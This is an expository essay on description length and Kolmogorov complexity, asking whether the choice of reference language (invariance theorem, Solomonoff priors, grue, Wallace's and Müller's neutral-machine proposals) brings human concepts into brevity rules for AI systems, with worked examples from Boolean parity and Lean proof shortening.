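# Description length, the choice of reference language, and the human reader

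## What description length measures, and against what

Description length is the number of symbols or bits it takes to specify an object in a stated language. Researchers in statistics, computer science and the philosophy of science use it to make the idea of simplicity exact, so that a simple object is one with a short description. The measure also has a practical use in AI safety. Suppose a developer wants a system that can prove theorems or design a city's transit network without holding any information about how people think or what they approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for more work on such systems, partly because when their output looks good to people, that is better evidence that it is good. The developer also wants people to be able to read the output. Preferring the output with the shortest description seems to meet both wishes, since a machine can count symbols without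 any knowledge of readers. But somebody has to choose the language in which the symbols are counted, and that choice may already bring human concepts into the system.

Rules of this kind are used to shorten proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs. AI provers rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts tend to write very long ones. One prover's solution to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines long and has sixteen times as many characters as the informal proof. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten such proofs without human-supplied examples of good simplifications. They adopted proof length, counted in Lean tokens, as a "natural notion of simplicity". In one version of the training, the reward was the fraction of the length removed, provided that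 Lean still accepted the result. After repeated rounds of shortening, the average proof length for miniF2F, a set of competition problems, fell from 334 tokens to 75.

Machine-written proofs have since become much more numerous. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and measured how much their proofs use reuse, which means proving a repeated piece once and citing it afterwards. The proofs achieve 31% of the shortening possible through reuse, compared with 73% for Mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs.

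### Languages, machines and shortest programs

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) introduce description length with the example of a coffee mug. A mug with a word printed on it takes longer to describe exactly than the same mug without the word, so the plain mug is simpler. They then compare two strings of a thousand digits, one all 9s and the other random. "One thousand 9s in a row" completely specifies the first string in about twenty-five characters. "A random thousand digit number" is also short, but it fits a vast number of strings, so it doesn't specify any one of them. Any object can be described at needless length, so its description length is the length of its shortest complete description.

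The *reference language* is the language, machine or library against which someone measures a description. In a language with only the ten digits, the thousand 9s take a thousand symbols. The saving appears only in a language that can express repetition. A *primitive* is an operation or concept that the reference language supplies without definition, as a pocket calculator supplies addition. A *library* is a collection of definitions and results that a description can use by name. Mathlib is such a library, and a Lean proof can cite one of its theorems by name, however long that theorem's own proof is.

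English phrases can be vague, so the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov used computer programs as descriptions instead. A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a suitable program, in the way that a laptop with an emulator can run games written for an old console. Fix one universal machine and call it U. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

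K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A one-line loop can print the thousand 9s. A program that prints the random digits has to contain them, so it is about as long as the string. The definition ignores running time, so a short program that takes a century to finish still counts as short. No procedure can compute K for every string, so working systems count something easier, such as the tokens in the shortest proof they have found so far.

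### The parity of eight variables

The parity function shows how much a single primitive can matter. It takes n yes/no variables and outputs yes when an odd number of them are yes. A lamp with a switch at each end of a hallway computes the parity of two variables, because flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Jukna's textbook *Boolean Function Complexity* describes the basic operations for building such functions. AND outputs yes when both inputs are yes, OR when at least one is, and NOT reverses its input. Exclusive-or outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes, so it is the parity of two variables.

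Here, the length of a formula is the number of times variables occur in it, so "x AND (NOT x OR y)" has length 3. This count leaves out the connectives, but the number of ANDs and ORs is always one less than the length. A formula of length 64 contains 63 of them.

Take a language with only AND, OR and NOT. The parity of two variables is then

(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)

and has length 4. For four variables, put the parity of the first pair in place of x and the parity of the second pair in place of y. Each of these has length 4 and appears twice, which makes 16. Another doubling gives eight variables and a length of 4 × 16 = 64. Every doubling of n multiplies the length by four, so the length is n² whenever n is a power of two.

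No formula in this language computes the parity of eight variables with a length below 64. The proof goes back to Khrapchenko in 1971, and *Gate elimination and formula lower bounds* (Rossman, 2019) presents it in a strengthened form. It relies on counting the pairs of inputs that differ in one variable and receive opposite answers. Parity has as many such pairs as a function can have, because changing any variable changes the answer. With eight variables, 128 inputs contain an even number of yeses and 128 an odd number. Each even input pairs with eight odd ones, which makes 1,024 pairs. Khrapchenko's theorem says that the length of any AND, OR and NOT formula is at least the square of the number of pairs divided by the product of the sizes of the two groups, which here is 1,024² / (128 × 128) = 64.

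If the language includes exclusive-or as a primitive, eight variables joined by seven exclusive-ors express the parity at length 8. No shorter expression is possible, because the parity depends on all eight variables.

In an intermediate case, the primitives are again AND, OR and NOT, but a description may define a new operation and then use it by name. The definition of exclusive-or has length 4 and the formula that uses it has length 8, for a total of 12.

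| Reference language | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| The same, with exclusive-or as a primitive | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| AND, OR, NOT, with exclusive-or defined once and then named | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Including the definition makes the total description longer for two variables but shorter for four, and the reduction keeps growing with n.

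Parity needs an even longer formula in a more restricted language. Suppose that every formula must be an OR of ANDs, with NOT applied only to single variables. Jukna shows that each AND must then include every variable, because an AND that left one out would accept two inputs of opposite parity. Each AND therefore accepts only one input, so parity of eight variables takes 128 ANDs, or 1,024 occurrences of variables.

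These differences affect which objects count as simple. The function that returns yes only when all eight variables are yes has length 8 in all of these languages. Under AND, OR and NOT, it is eight times shorter than parity, so a system that selects the shorter function will choose it whenever both fit the task. Adding exclusive-or as a primitive makes the two functions equal in length.

### Free definitions and charged definitions

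The output's length is 8 if the reference language already defines exclusive-or, and 12 if the output has to include the definition.

The *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y as extra input, with the length of y not counted. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a string that repeats one long, complicated sequence many times. The string's ordinary complexity is roughly that of the sequence, but if the machine already has one copy of the sequence, a very short program can produce the string by copying it. If y is a library, K(x|y) is the length of a proof or design whose author may cite the library without including its contents.

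If definitions don't count toward a description's length and anyone may add them, brevity is meaningless. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that every string, however complicated, has complexity 1 on some universal machine, because the builder can store the string in the hardware. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, raises the same possibility for proofs, where an "abstraction" that shortens a proof could be a primitive that stands for all of it. Including definitions in the length prevents this. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a programming language in which a variable j already holds a long string. The program "print j" is short, but its translation into the computer's native assembly language has to contain the whole string.

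The length of a definition also depends on the language it is written in. Exclusive-or adds 4 to the total because AND, OR and NOT are primitives, which need no definition. Rathmanner and Hutter prefer assembly language as a base because they consider it "rather unbiased", and they ask that a reference machine be "natural", meaning that it has no extreme bias towards particular strings. They also concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Counting the length of definitions therefore still leaves open which primitives to write them in.

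How much that choice affects the total length depends on reuse. If a system writes a hundred parity formulas on eight variables and counts the definition of exclusive-or once, the total length is 804, compared with 800 if the definition isn't counted. For a single formula, the four occurrences in the definition increase the length by half.

Gu and colleagues count the tokens in a proof as written, ignoring comments, line breaks and the length of names. When a proof cites a Mathlib theorem, their count includes the citation but not the theorem's proof or anything that proof relies on. The *wrapped length* of a definition or proof is its length as written, with library items cited by name. Its *unwrapped length* is its length after every library name is replaced by the primitives that define it. Expressions with the same wrapped length can have very different unwrapped lengths. If the seven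 exclusive-ors combine the eight variables in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, the wrapped length is 8 and the unwrapped length is 64. If they combine the variables one at a time from left to right, the wrapped length is still 8, but the unwrapped length is 382, because each step contains two copies of everything before it.

### Short to write, quick to check, easy to understand

People who ask for short outputs often also want proofs that a computer can check quickly or that a reader can follow, but length is an imperfect guide to both.

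A single word in a Lean proof can set off a long automatic search, so a short proof can be slow to check. Gu and colleagues found that shortening proofs usually made them faster to check. Of 75 proofs of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, 50 checked more than 10% faster afterwards, including 22 that checked more than 50% faster. In several cases, though, the shorter proof was much slower, usually because it replaced a longer, more efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case. The researchers then had the system minimise Lean's measure of computational work instead of length. On miniF2F, the slow proofs disappeared, the number that sped up by more than 10% rose from 114 to 138 out of 194, and the proofs came out slightly longer. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) report only a weak correlation between a proof's length and the time Lean takes to check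 it, which they attribute to commands that are short to write but need a lot of computation to run.

Understanding is harder to measure. Wolfram's working standard is that "a human can follow and reproduce" the proof, and by that standard Wolfram's own best-known result in logic fails. In 2000 Wolfram used an automated theorem prover to show that a single axiom yields the whole of Boolean algebra, the algebra of AND, OR and NOT:

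((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The dot can stand for NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. Wolfram also showed that no simpler axiom works. The proof takes 307 steps, and a computer can check it easily. Wolfram says nobody has made much progress in understanding it in twenty-five years.

Shortening the proof has not made it easier to understand. The part that proves a·b = b·a takes 104 steps with lemmas (intermediate results) and 83,314 applications of the axiom without them. Wolfram found 49 lemmas that occur in the proofs of all of more than a thousand related theorems, and treated them as axioms. This cut the proof of a·b = b·a from 101 lemmas to 51, but it seemed no clearer. Adding two lemmas cut the proof of another theorem from 56 steps to 9, but Wolfram still found the steps "remarkably hard to follow".

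This case is extreme, and brevity may still help in others. A proof of several thousand lines is very likely harder to read with redundant steps than without them, and Gu and colleagues build on that assumption. They record tokens, checking time and the value of shortened proofs as training data, but they do not test readers. Cutting padding can remove one obstacle to understanding, but whether a reader can follow what remains also depends on knowing the lemmas and operations that the proof uses.

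### Four positions on the choice of language

There are four main positions on whether the choice of reference language brings human concepts into a rule of brevity. The first is that the choice ultimately doesn't matter, because any universal machine can imitate any other by using one translating program of fixed length. The second is that the choice matters, but a neutral language can be defined mathematically, without reference to people. The third is that the vocabulary should come from the world, whose regularities make certain concepts useful to any learner, human or not. The fourth is that every description length depends on a reader, because a description can be short only for a receiver who already has the language and definitions it uses.

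## The view that the choice of language washes out

If a single program can translate every description from one language to another, changing the language alters each description's length by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters less as descriptions get longer or data accumulate. Mathematicians have proved precise versions of both claims. But the choice of language can still affect how a handful of finished outputs are ranked, because the fixed amount can be larger than the differences between their lengths.

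### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on each. The invariance theorem is the inequality

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x,

where c depends on the two machines but not on x.

Because U is universal, it has an interpreter for V, which is a program s that makes U run any V-program as V would. Let p be the shortest V-program for x. Putting s in front of p gives a program that makes U output x and has length length(s) + K_V(x). The shortest U-program for x can't be longer than this one, so the inequality holds with c = length(s).

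The number c is the *translation constant* from V to U. Swapping the machines gives another constant, the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. The proof also requires that U can detect where s ends and p begins. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, ensures this by using machines on which no complete program is the beginning of another.

Parity gives a small example of a translation constant. For n variables, where n is at least four, its description has length n if exclusive-or is a primitive and n + 4 if exclusive-or must first be defined. The definition serves as the interpreter, and its length, 4, is the constant. That is a third of the total length for eight variables and 0.4% for a thousand.

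For any two fixed universal machines, the difference in complexity per symbol also shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the field. If the two complexities differ by at most 500 bits, the difference for a million-bit string is at most 0.0005 bits per symbol. Many researchers conclude that Kolmogorov complexity is, for most purposes, a property of the string itself.

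The theorem applies to universal languages, and a practical language may not be universal. In a language with only AND, OR and NOT and no definitions, the extra length needed to express the parity of n bits grows with n, so no constant bounds it. To avoid this, the writer needs a way to introduce a definition and reuse it, which every universal machine provides.

Vitányi also states the theorem for conditional complexity K(x|y), with a constant that depends on neither x nor y. If two developers both supply Mathlib as y, switching machines therefore changes the complexity by at most that constant. The theorem doesn't cover a switch from Mathlib to a different library. A proof may then have to include every definition and theorem it needs that the new library lacks, and the added length can be as large as the missing material.

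### A prior made from coin flips

The claim about accumulating data concerns prediction. A *prior* is a set of probabilities that someone gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to build one from description length. Feed a universal machine a random program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The flips begin with any particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L), so a ten-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries and a twenty-bit program about once in a million. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

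M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p that make U's output begin with x.

A program for x is minimal if no shorter beginning of it produces x. Strings with short programs receive most of the probability. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1 equals the prior of x followed by 1, divided by the prior of x.

A different machine gives a different prior, but the interpreter limits the difference. With probability 2^(−c), the coin flips spell out U's interpreter for V, and from then on U behaves like V. So M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) times M_V(x) for every x.

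This inequality limits how much worse one machine's predictions can be than another's. A standard scoring rule penalizes a forecaster one bit for giving probability 1/2 to what then happens, two bits for 1/4, three bits for 1/8, and so on. On any sequence, however long, U's total penalty exceeds V's by at most c bits. If c is 500 and the sequence has a million bits, the average excess is at most 0.0005 bits per prediction.

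Predictions from different Solomonoff priors also converge. If a computable process generates the data, then with probability 1 they all approach the true probabilities. An example with two hypotheses shows why the starting point loses its influence. Anna begins with odds of a million to one that a coin is fair rather than two-headed, and Ben begins with the reverse odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin. After twenty heads, Anna is close to even odds. After forty, she gives odds of about a million to one for the two-headed coin, and Ben gives far higher odds.

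Sterkenburg accepts these theorems but denies that they make the choice of machine unimportant. For each pair of Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which the predictions never come to agree, although no program can generate such a sequence. More importantly for a rule of brevity, the convergence follows from giving every hypothesis in the class some positive probability, so it doesn't depend on preferring short descriptions. The predictions would still converge eventually if a long program were given a million times the weight of a short one. Sterkenburg also shows that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing each hypothesis's initial weight. The theorems guarantee that this choice will eventually stop mattering for prediction, but they give no reason to prefer one choice over another.

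### Emeralds and the word "grue"

The standard challenge to language-based simplicity comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people expect emeralds to be green in the future. The same observations fit the hypothesis that emeralds are green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. It seems natural to reject this hypothesis as needlessly complicated.

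Goodman replies that the complication depends on the vocabulary. In his example, "grue" means green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. A speaker who has only these two colour words can state the odd hypothesis briefly, as "all emeralds are grue", but has to state the ordinary one as "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". Green and blue can be defined from grue and bleen in the same way as grue and bleen from green and blue, so counting words can't show which pair to start from. Goodman's solution favours the words that people have relied on in past predictions, which ties simplicity to a community of speakers.

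Anna and Ben came to agree because each head was twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. But a green emerald found before 2030 is equally likely under "green" and "grue", so finding more of them doesn't change the odds from their prior value.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies that the vocabulary has only a limited effect, because it adds fixed overheads that matter less than how fast descriptions grow as a learning problem gets bigger. Suppose the objects to be classified are strings of n bits, and take some class of hypotheses about them. For a language L, find the shortest description of each hypothesis, and let κ_L(n) be the length of the longest of these. Replacing "green" with a phrase about grue and bleen at every occurrence might multiply κ_L(n) by ten or so. If the language allows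 definitions, the speaker can define "green" once, which adds only a constant. Neither change turns polynomial growth, such as n², into exponential growth, such as 2^n. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which becomes less important as learning problems become more complicated.

Aaronson also gives an arithmetical version. Imagine a programming language that has no multiplication and offers only the strange function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would define multiplication in terms of F and then forget about F. If the language also has addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, one line is enough:

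x · z = F(x, (x + z)/2) − 17x + (x + z)/2.

Every later program can use the product by name, so the awkward primitive adds one line to the total, however long the programs become.

Aaronson makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power, such as one that limits how deeply expressions can be nested. For example, if every formula must be an OR of ANDs, the parity of sixteen variables has length 524,288, compared with 16 when exclusive-or is a primitive, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson compares this to someone who has never learned differential equations, to whom Newton's mechanics would seem as unwieldy as the old astronomy of epicycles because both would amount to huge tables of numbers. A few new words would not remove the difference, because it comes from what the person can express.

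This is a good argument about growth rates, but κ_L(n) is the length of the worst case in a class of hypotheses, so it can't be used to tell which of two particular hypotheses is shorter. Aaronson accepts that the choice between green and grue could matter to someone who wants to predict the colour of emeralds by preferring simple hypotheses. He also leaves open why green and multiplication go "with the grain" of the world while grue and F go against it, and regards that as a question about the world more than about human concepts.

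### Ranking a few finished outputs

A developer who uses brevity to choose among outputs is usually in the small-n case. If a planning system produces two transit plans and the developer wants to keep the shorter one, the choice depends on the order of their lengths. A constant that is a negligible share of the total length can still change that order.

Suppose that U's interpreter for V and V's interpreter for U each take 500 bits. On U, the shortest description of plan A is 300 bits and that of plan B is 400. By the invariance theorem, A's length on V can be at most 800 bits, and B's must be at least 400 − 500 = −100 bits, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore allows A's length on V to be 301 bits and B's to be 1.

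A machine with these lengths is easy to design. V reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 1, V prints plan B. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the input as U would. Plan B then has length 1, and plan A has length 301. V can run any U-program by adding one bit to it. U's interpreter for V has to contain the 400-bit description of plan B and a short instruction for checking the first bit. If that instruction takes no more than 100 bits, both translation constants are within the stated 500. Measured by shortest programs, A is 2^100 times as probable as B under U's prior, while B is 2^300 times as probable as A under V's.

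The general rule follows from applying the theorem once in each direction. Moving from U to V can lengthen the shorter plan by at most one translation constant and shorten the longer plan by at most the other. The plans are therefore certain to keep their order if the gap between them on U is larger than the sum of the constants, which here is 1,000 bits. For example, plans of 3,000 and 4,200 bits on U would keep their order, because on V the first would take at most 3,500 bits and the second at least 3,700. If the gap is smaller than the sum, the theorem can't rule out a reversal.

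A machine with plan B stored inside it is artificial, but switching between ordinary languages can also reverse which of two functions has the shorter description. An example is the pair made up of the function that returns yes only when all of ten variables are yes and the parity function of eight variables.

| Function | AND, OR, NOT, with exclusive-or defined once and then named | Exclusive-or as a primitive |
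|---|---|---|
| AND of ten variables | 10 | 10 |
| Parity of eight variables | 12 | 8 |

The AND is shorter in one language and the parity is shorter in the other. The translation constants are 4 in one direction and 0 in the other, and the gap of 2 is smaller than their sum.

This reversal persists in larger problems. For any n from four upwards, the AND of n + 2 variables has length n + 2, while the parity of n variables has length n + 4 if the description has to define exclusive-or and n if it doesn't. With n = 1,024, the parity has length 1,028 or 1,024, a difference of less than half a percent, but the AND, at 1,026, still lies between them. Aaronson is right that the effect of vocabulary becomes a smaller share of the total as problems grow, but it can still determine which of two close competitors is shorter at every size.

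How often a change of language reverses which candidate is shorter depends on how close the candidates are in length and how large the constants are. A system that compares a padded proof with a version a tenth as long may be safe under any pair of languages its designers would seriously consider, but someone would have to measure the interpreters to know. A system that searches for the shortest possible output is likely to end up comparing candidates of nearly equal length, where the invariance theorem's guarantee is weakest.

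### Machines built after the fact

By storing outputs in the machine, a builder can make the description lengths of any finite collection follow any chosen order. For three plans, A, B and C, the builder can make a machine that prints the first choice on the input 1, the second on 01 and the third on 001, and that runs anything after 000 as a program for U. The plans then have lengths 1, 2 and 3 in the chosen order. The machine is still universal, because it can run every U-program after three extra bits. The builder can produce infinitely many such machines by lengthening the marker that introduces a U-program.

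This proves that universality alone does not restrict how a finite set of outputs is ranked. Every possible order has infinitely many universal machines that produce it. The invariance theorem still holds for each machine, but the constants differ between machines and have no common upper limit. Sterkenburg makes the same point about a single sequence, for which the difference between the complexities on two machines "can be literally anything" if the machines are chosen after the sequence.

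The result doesn't prove that languages in actual use disagree. The builder of the three-plan machine has to know the plans already, and an interpreter for that machine on U has to contain them. A developer can prevent this kind of tampering by fixing the language before the system produces any output. Admitting only machines with short interpreters on some agreed machine also prevents it, but the choice of agreed machine then needs a justification, which proposals for a "natural" machine try to provide. Fixing the language in advance still allows a subtler influence, because a library written years earlier can shorten some kinds of plan and not others.

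The same construction works for predictions. Suppose a string d records the colours of a thousand emeralds, all green. We can build a machine that prints d followed by "blue" for ever when given the input 1, and that runs the rest of the input as U would when the input starts with 0. This machine's prior gives d a probability of 1/2 + M_U(d)/2, and gives d followed by blue a probability of at least 1/2. The predicted probability that the next emerald is blue is therefore at least 1/(1 + M_U(d)). If M_U(d) is one in a million, this is above 0.99999.

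This example is consistent with the convergence theorem, which applies to machines fixed before the data arrive and does not establish when a particular pair will agree. If the next emerald is green, that observation eliminates the stored hypothesis, and this machine predicts as U does from then on. But someone can then build another machine around the thousand and one observations.

### Neth's dilemma

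No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior, although the discussion so far has treated it as something a forecaster could use. Computing it would require knowing which programs eventually print a given string, but some programs run for ever, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will print the string. Researchers usually approximate the prior, for example by ignoring programs above a certain length and stopping the others after a fixed number of steps. Solomonoff argued that the uncomputable prior could still serve as a "gold standard" for systems that people can build.

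In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that supporters can't combine this response with the appeal to convergence. Sterkenburg discusses the argument and gives a short proof of the result it relies on, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction.

Putnam's method defeats any computable predictor by building an infinite sequence one bit at a time. It sets each bit to a value that the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, because the predictor is computable and the rule for choosing bits is simple. Yet the predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole sequence probability zero.

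We can build a sequence that Laplace's rule of succession predicts badly by always choosing the bit it gives the lower probability, and choosing 0 when there is a tie. After n bits, of which k were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so we choose 0. It then falls to 1/3, so we choose 1, which returns it to 1/2. Repeating these steps produces 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. The pattern is easy to notice, but the rule's predictions depend only on how many 0s and 1s have appeared, not on their order. It gives the first twenty bits a probability of about one in 3.9 million.

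A second predictor could put half its initial weight on "0 and 1 alternate for ever" and the other half on Laplace's rule. After twenty observations of the alternating sequence, it gives each correct next bit a probability close to 1, while Laplace's rule stays close to 1/2, and this disagreement is permanent. The probability that the alternation will last for ever approaches 1 under the mixed predictor and remains 0 under Laplace's rule. Putnam's method also produces a sequence that the mixed predictor fails to learn, but it differs from the one that Laplace's rule fails to learn.

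Sterkenburg shows that, at any finite stage, an approximation to the Solomonoff prior can be any computable predictor, even one that may look as crude as Laplace's rule. For any such predictor, someone can design a universal machine and set finite limits on program length and running time under which the machine emulates only that predictor. Raising the limits later recovers a full Solomonoff prior.

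Solomonoff priors converge because each gives positive probability to everything that any other does, but they are uncomputable, so nobody can run them. Computable approximations can be run, but two of them may rule out different sequences and never agree. Approximations based on different universal machines are among those that may disagree, so the choice of language can then have a permanent effect.

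Permanent disagreement is possible but not inevitable. If the bits come from tosses of an ordinary coin, two equal bits in a row will soon appear and refute the alternation hypothesis, and from then on the mixed predictor and Laplace's rule give identical predictions. A supporter might try to guarantee agreement by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But by Putnam's argument, everyone using those approximations would then have ruled out some computable sequence before seeing any data, which is the kind of assumption a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

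Supporters can also reply that a forecaster's real probabilities are those of the Solomonoff prior, and that the approximations are only tools for estimating them. On this view, two programs that give different estimates don't represent different beliefs, just as two calculators with different rounding errors don't represent different beliefs about π.

Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if an agent could really have an uncomputable prior. But it is hard to see how such a prior could be the agent's own, since a person or a computer is a physical system and plausibly can represent and act on only computable probabilities. The comparison with π is also weaker than it looks, because the maker of a calculator can guarantee that the tenth decimal is correct, whereas Sterkenburg proves that an extra stage of calculation need not bring the estimate of a Solomonoff prediction closer to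 its true value. The forecaster must stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule decides when, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, which has its own blind spot. If no computable rule decides, a computer could not have made the prediction.

The reply makes little practical difference for a system that ranks proofs or transit plans. Such a system acts on the lengths it calculates, as Gu and colleagues' system acts on counts of Lean tokens. Even if the designers regard these lengths as estimates of an ideal complexity, the language they measure in affects which output the system returns.

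## The view that mathematics can pick out a neutral language

If the choice of language can affect which output a system returns, a developer who wants to keep human concepts out of that choice needs a language that does not depend on any reader. Researchers have looked for one in the smallest possible computer, in natural ways of encoding data, in an average over all universal machines, and in experiments that run trillions of small machines.

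### The simplest universal machine

In *How to do Inductive Inference using Information Theory*, a 1993 talk, the computer scientist Chris Wallace argues that a person's prior usually comes from an older prior and some data, so the first prior of all ought to express total ignorance. Statisticians have struggled to agree on which probabilities do that, partly because the answer seems to depend on the language in which they state the hypotheses. Wallace instead puts the prior into the design of a universal machine. People build richer machines from more primitive ones, and tracing that history backwards leads to a simplest universal machine, which would stop being universal if simplified further. Wallace defines complete ignorance as the state of knowledge that this machine represents. By Wallace's estimate it has about 100 internal states, and it would need hundreds of binary digits of instruction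 before it could add two numbers.

The machines are Turing machines, which work on a tape of symbols. At each step, the machine reads one symbol and finds the table entry for that symbol and the machine's current state. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

Wallace measures simplicity by counting states, but a designer can trade states for symbols. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that two states are enough for a universal machine if the tape can carry enough different symbols, and that two symbols are enough if there are enough states. Someone who counts states and someone who counts symbols will therefore choose different machines. Counting the bits in a machine's table of rules takes both into account, but that count is itself a description length, with the table's format as its reference language. In a common format, a machine with two symbols and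 n states has 2n entries with 4n + 2 options each, so a table for 100 states takes about 1,730 bits. Someone who began from a different kind of computer would need a different format and might find a different machine simplest.

The proposal rules out the crudest tampering, since a machine with a transit plan stored inside it can't be among the smallest by any of these counts. Wallace also notes that a few hundred digits are enough to program any Turing machine to multiply, so small machines may not differ by very much, though a few hundred bits can still decide a close ranking.

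The simplest machine can also give surprising results for short objects. Wallace says that this machine would make the opening digits of π much more probable than a patternless number of the same length, because a very easy program generates them. This is doubtful for the seven digits in Wallace's example. Listing them takes about 24 bits, while a program for π needs arithmetic, and addition alone takes hundreds of bits. A 500-bit program would be shorter than a plain list only after about 150 digits.

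### Natural encodings

Rathmanner and Hutter want the reference machine to be "natural". They argue that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding, which is a rule that turns an object, such as a photograph, into a string, and that a natural encoding is easier to defend. Most people would accept a rule that lists the pixels row by row, but would object to one that gives a single favoured photograph the code 0.

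Changing the encoding can alter description lengths as much as changing the machine can. For example, functions of eight yes/no variables can be described with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose that someone stores each eight-bit input with its last bit replaced by the parity of all eight. No information is lost, because the parity of the eight stored bits is the original last bit. The parity of the original bits now has length 1 instead of 64, since it is the last stored bit, and the original last bit now has length 64 instead of 1.

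The same rewriting converts each encoding into the other, so the two are related in the same way as green and grue. The first looks more natural, but the second isn't outlandish, since computers routinely store parity bits to detect errors.

The argument works best for measurements. A camera's sensor delivers pixels in some order, and nobody chose that order to shorten the description of a particular photograph. Proofs and city plans don't come from an instrument, and their most natural encodings are notations like Lean's, which people designed for their own use. A developer who defends an encoding of a proof as natural may therefore be defending a human vocabulary.

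### Averaging over machines

Averaging over every universal machine still requires a choice of weights, which amounts to choosing a single machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies averages that give each universal machine a positive weight and add up the weighted Solomonoff priors. Young proves that every such average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine, as long as a program can approximate the weights from below. Every Solomonoff prior is also an average of this kind.

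The ranking of the two transit plans depends heavily on the weights. Plans A and B took 300 and 400 bits on U, but 301 bits and 1 bit on V, the machine with B stored inside it. If we average the two machines and count only the shortest programs, A ranks above B only if V's share of the weight is below about 2^(−299). Young reaches a similar conclusion about the search for natural machines, which Hutter listed as an open problem in 2009. Young argues that if some class of universal machines is better suited to induction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights on all of them.

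Markus Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tries to derive the weights from the machines themselves. Machine V can emulate machine U after reading a single bit, while U needs hundreds of bits to emulate V. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, so a machine's weight should reflect how easily other machines can emulate it.

A machine that has read part of its input behaves from then on like a different machine, so one can take a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine and gives it one more bit of input. At least one of the two possible bits leaves a machine that is still universal. If both do, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one does, the walk uses that bit. The same step is then repeated from the new machine. Müller hoped that, wherever the walk began, it would spend a definite fraction of its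 steps at each machine in the long run. Those fractions would form a *stationary distribution*, a set of weights that stays the same after another step.

For example, suppose that the walk between two invented machines, Bad and Nice, moves from Bad to Nice with probability 1/2 at each step, and from Nice to Bad with probability 1/1,000. The flows balance when Nice has 500 times the weight of Bad, so Bad ends up with 1/501 of the total without anyone having to say which machine is natural.

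With all universal machines included, Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof builds an endless series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The walk leaves the series with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the chance that it never leaves is

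1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning. Because every universal machine can reach every other, a walk that starts at any of them may also never return. Each machine's long-run share is therefore zero, and weights that are all zero can't add up to one. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, since each machine in the series mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

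The method does work on some smaller classes. In Müller's example, the designer picks a universal machine U and a short "reset" string, then alters every machine so that it switches to U whenever the reset string appears in its input. The walk now keeps returning to U, and a stationary distribution exists. But the designer has still chosen a reference machine, because with a reset string of k bits, the altered version of U gets at least 2^(−k) of the total weight, which is a quarter when k is 2.

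Restricted classes still have some attractive properties. If a class contains, for every machine, the machine that prints the same output with 0s and 1s exchanged, then 10111 and 01000 get equal probability, even if individual machines favour one of them. When V can emulate U after one bit, Müller's looser bounds on the weights guarantee only that V's weight is at most twice U's, whatever V has stored. The exact weights are in general uncomputable.

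### Renaming the outputs

Müller gives another proof of the negative result, and it better explains why the method fails. The proof uses reversible, computable rules for renaming strings, like the one that replaced the last bit with a parity. Applying any such rule to every output of a universal machine produces another universal machine, and the renamed machines emulate one another in exactly the same pattern as the originals. The walk must therefore give a string and its new name the same probability. But repeated renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings can all have the same probability only if it is zero.

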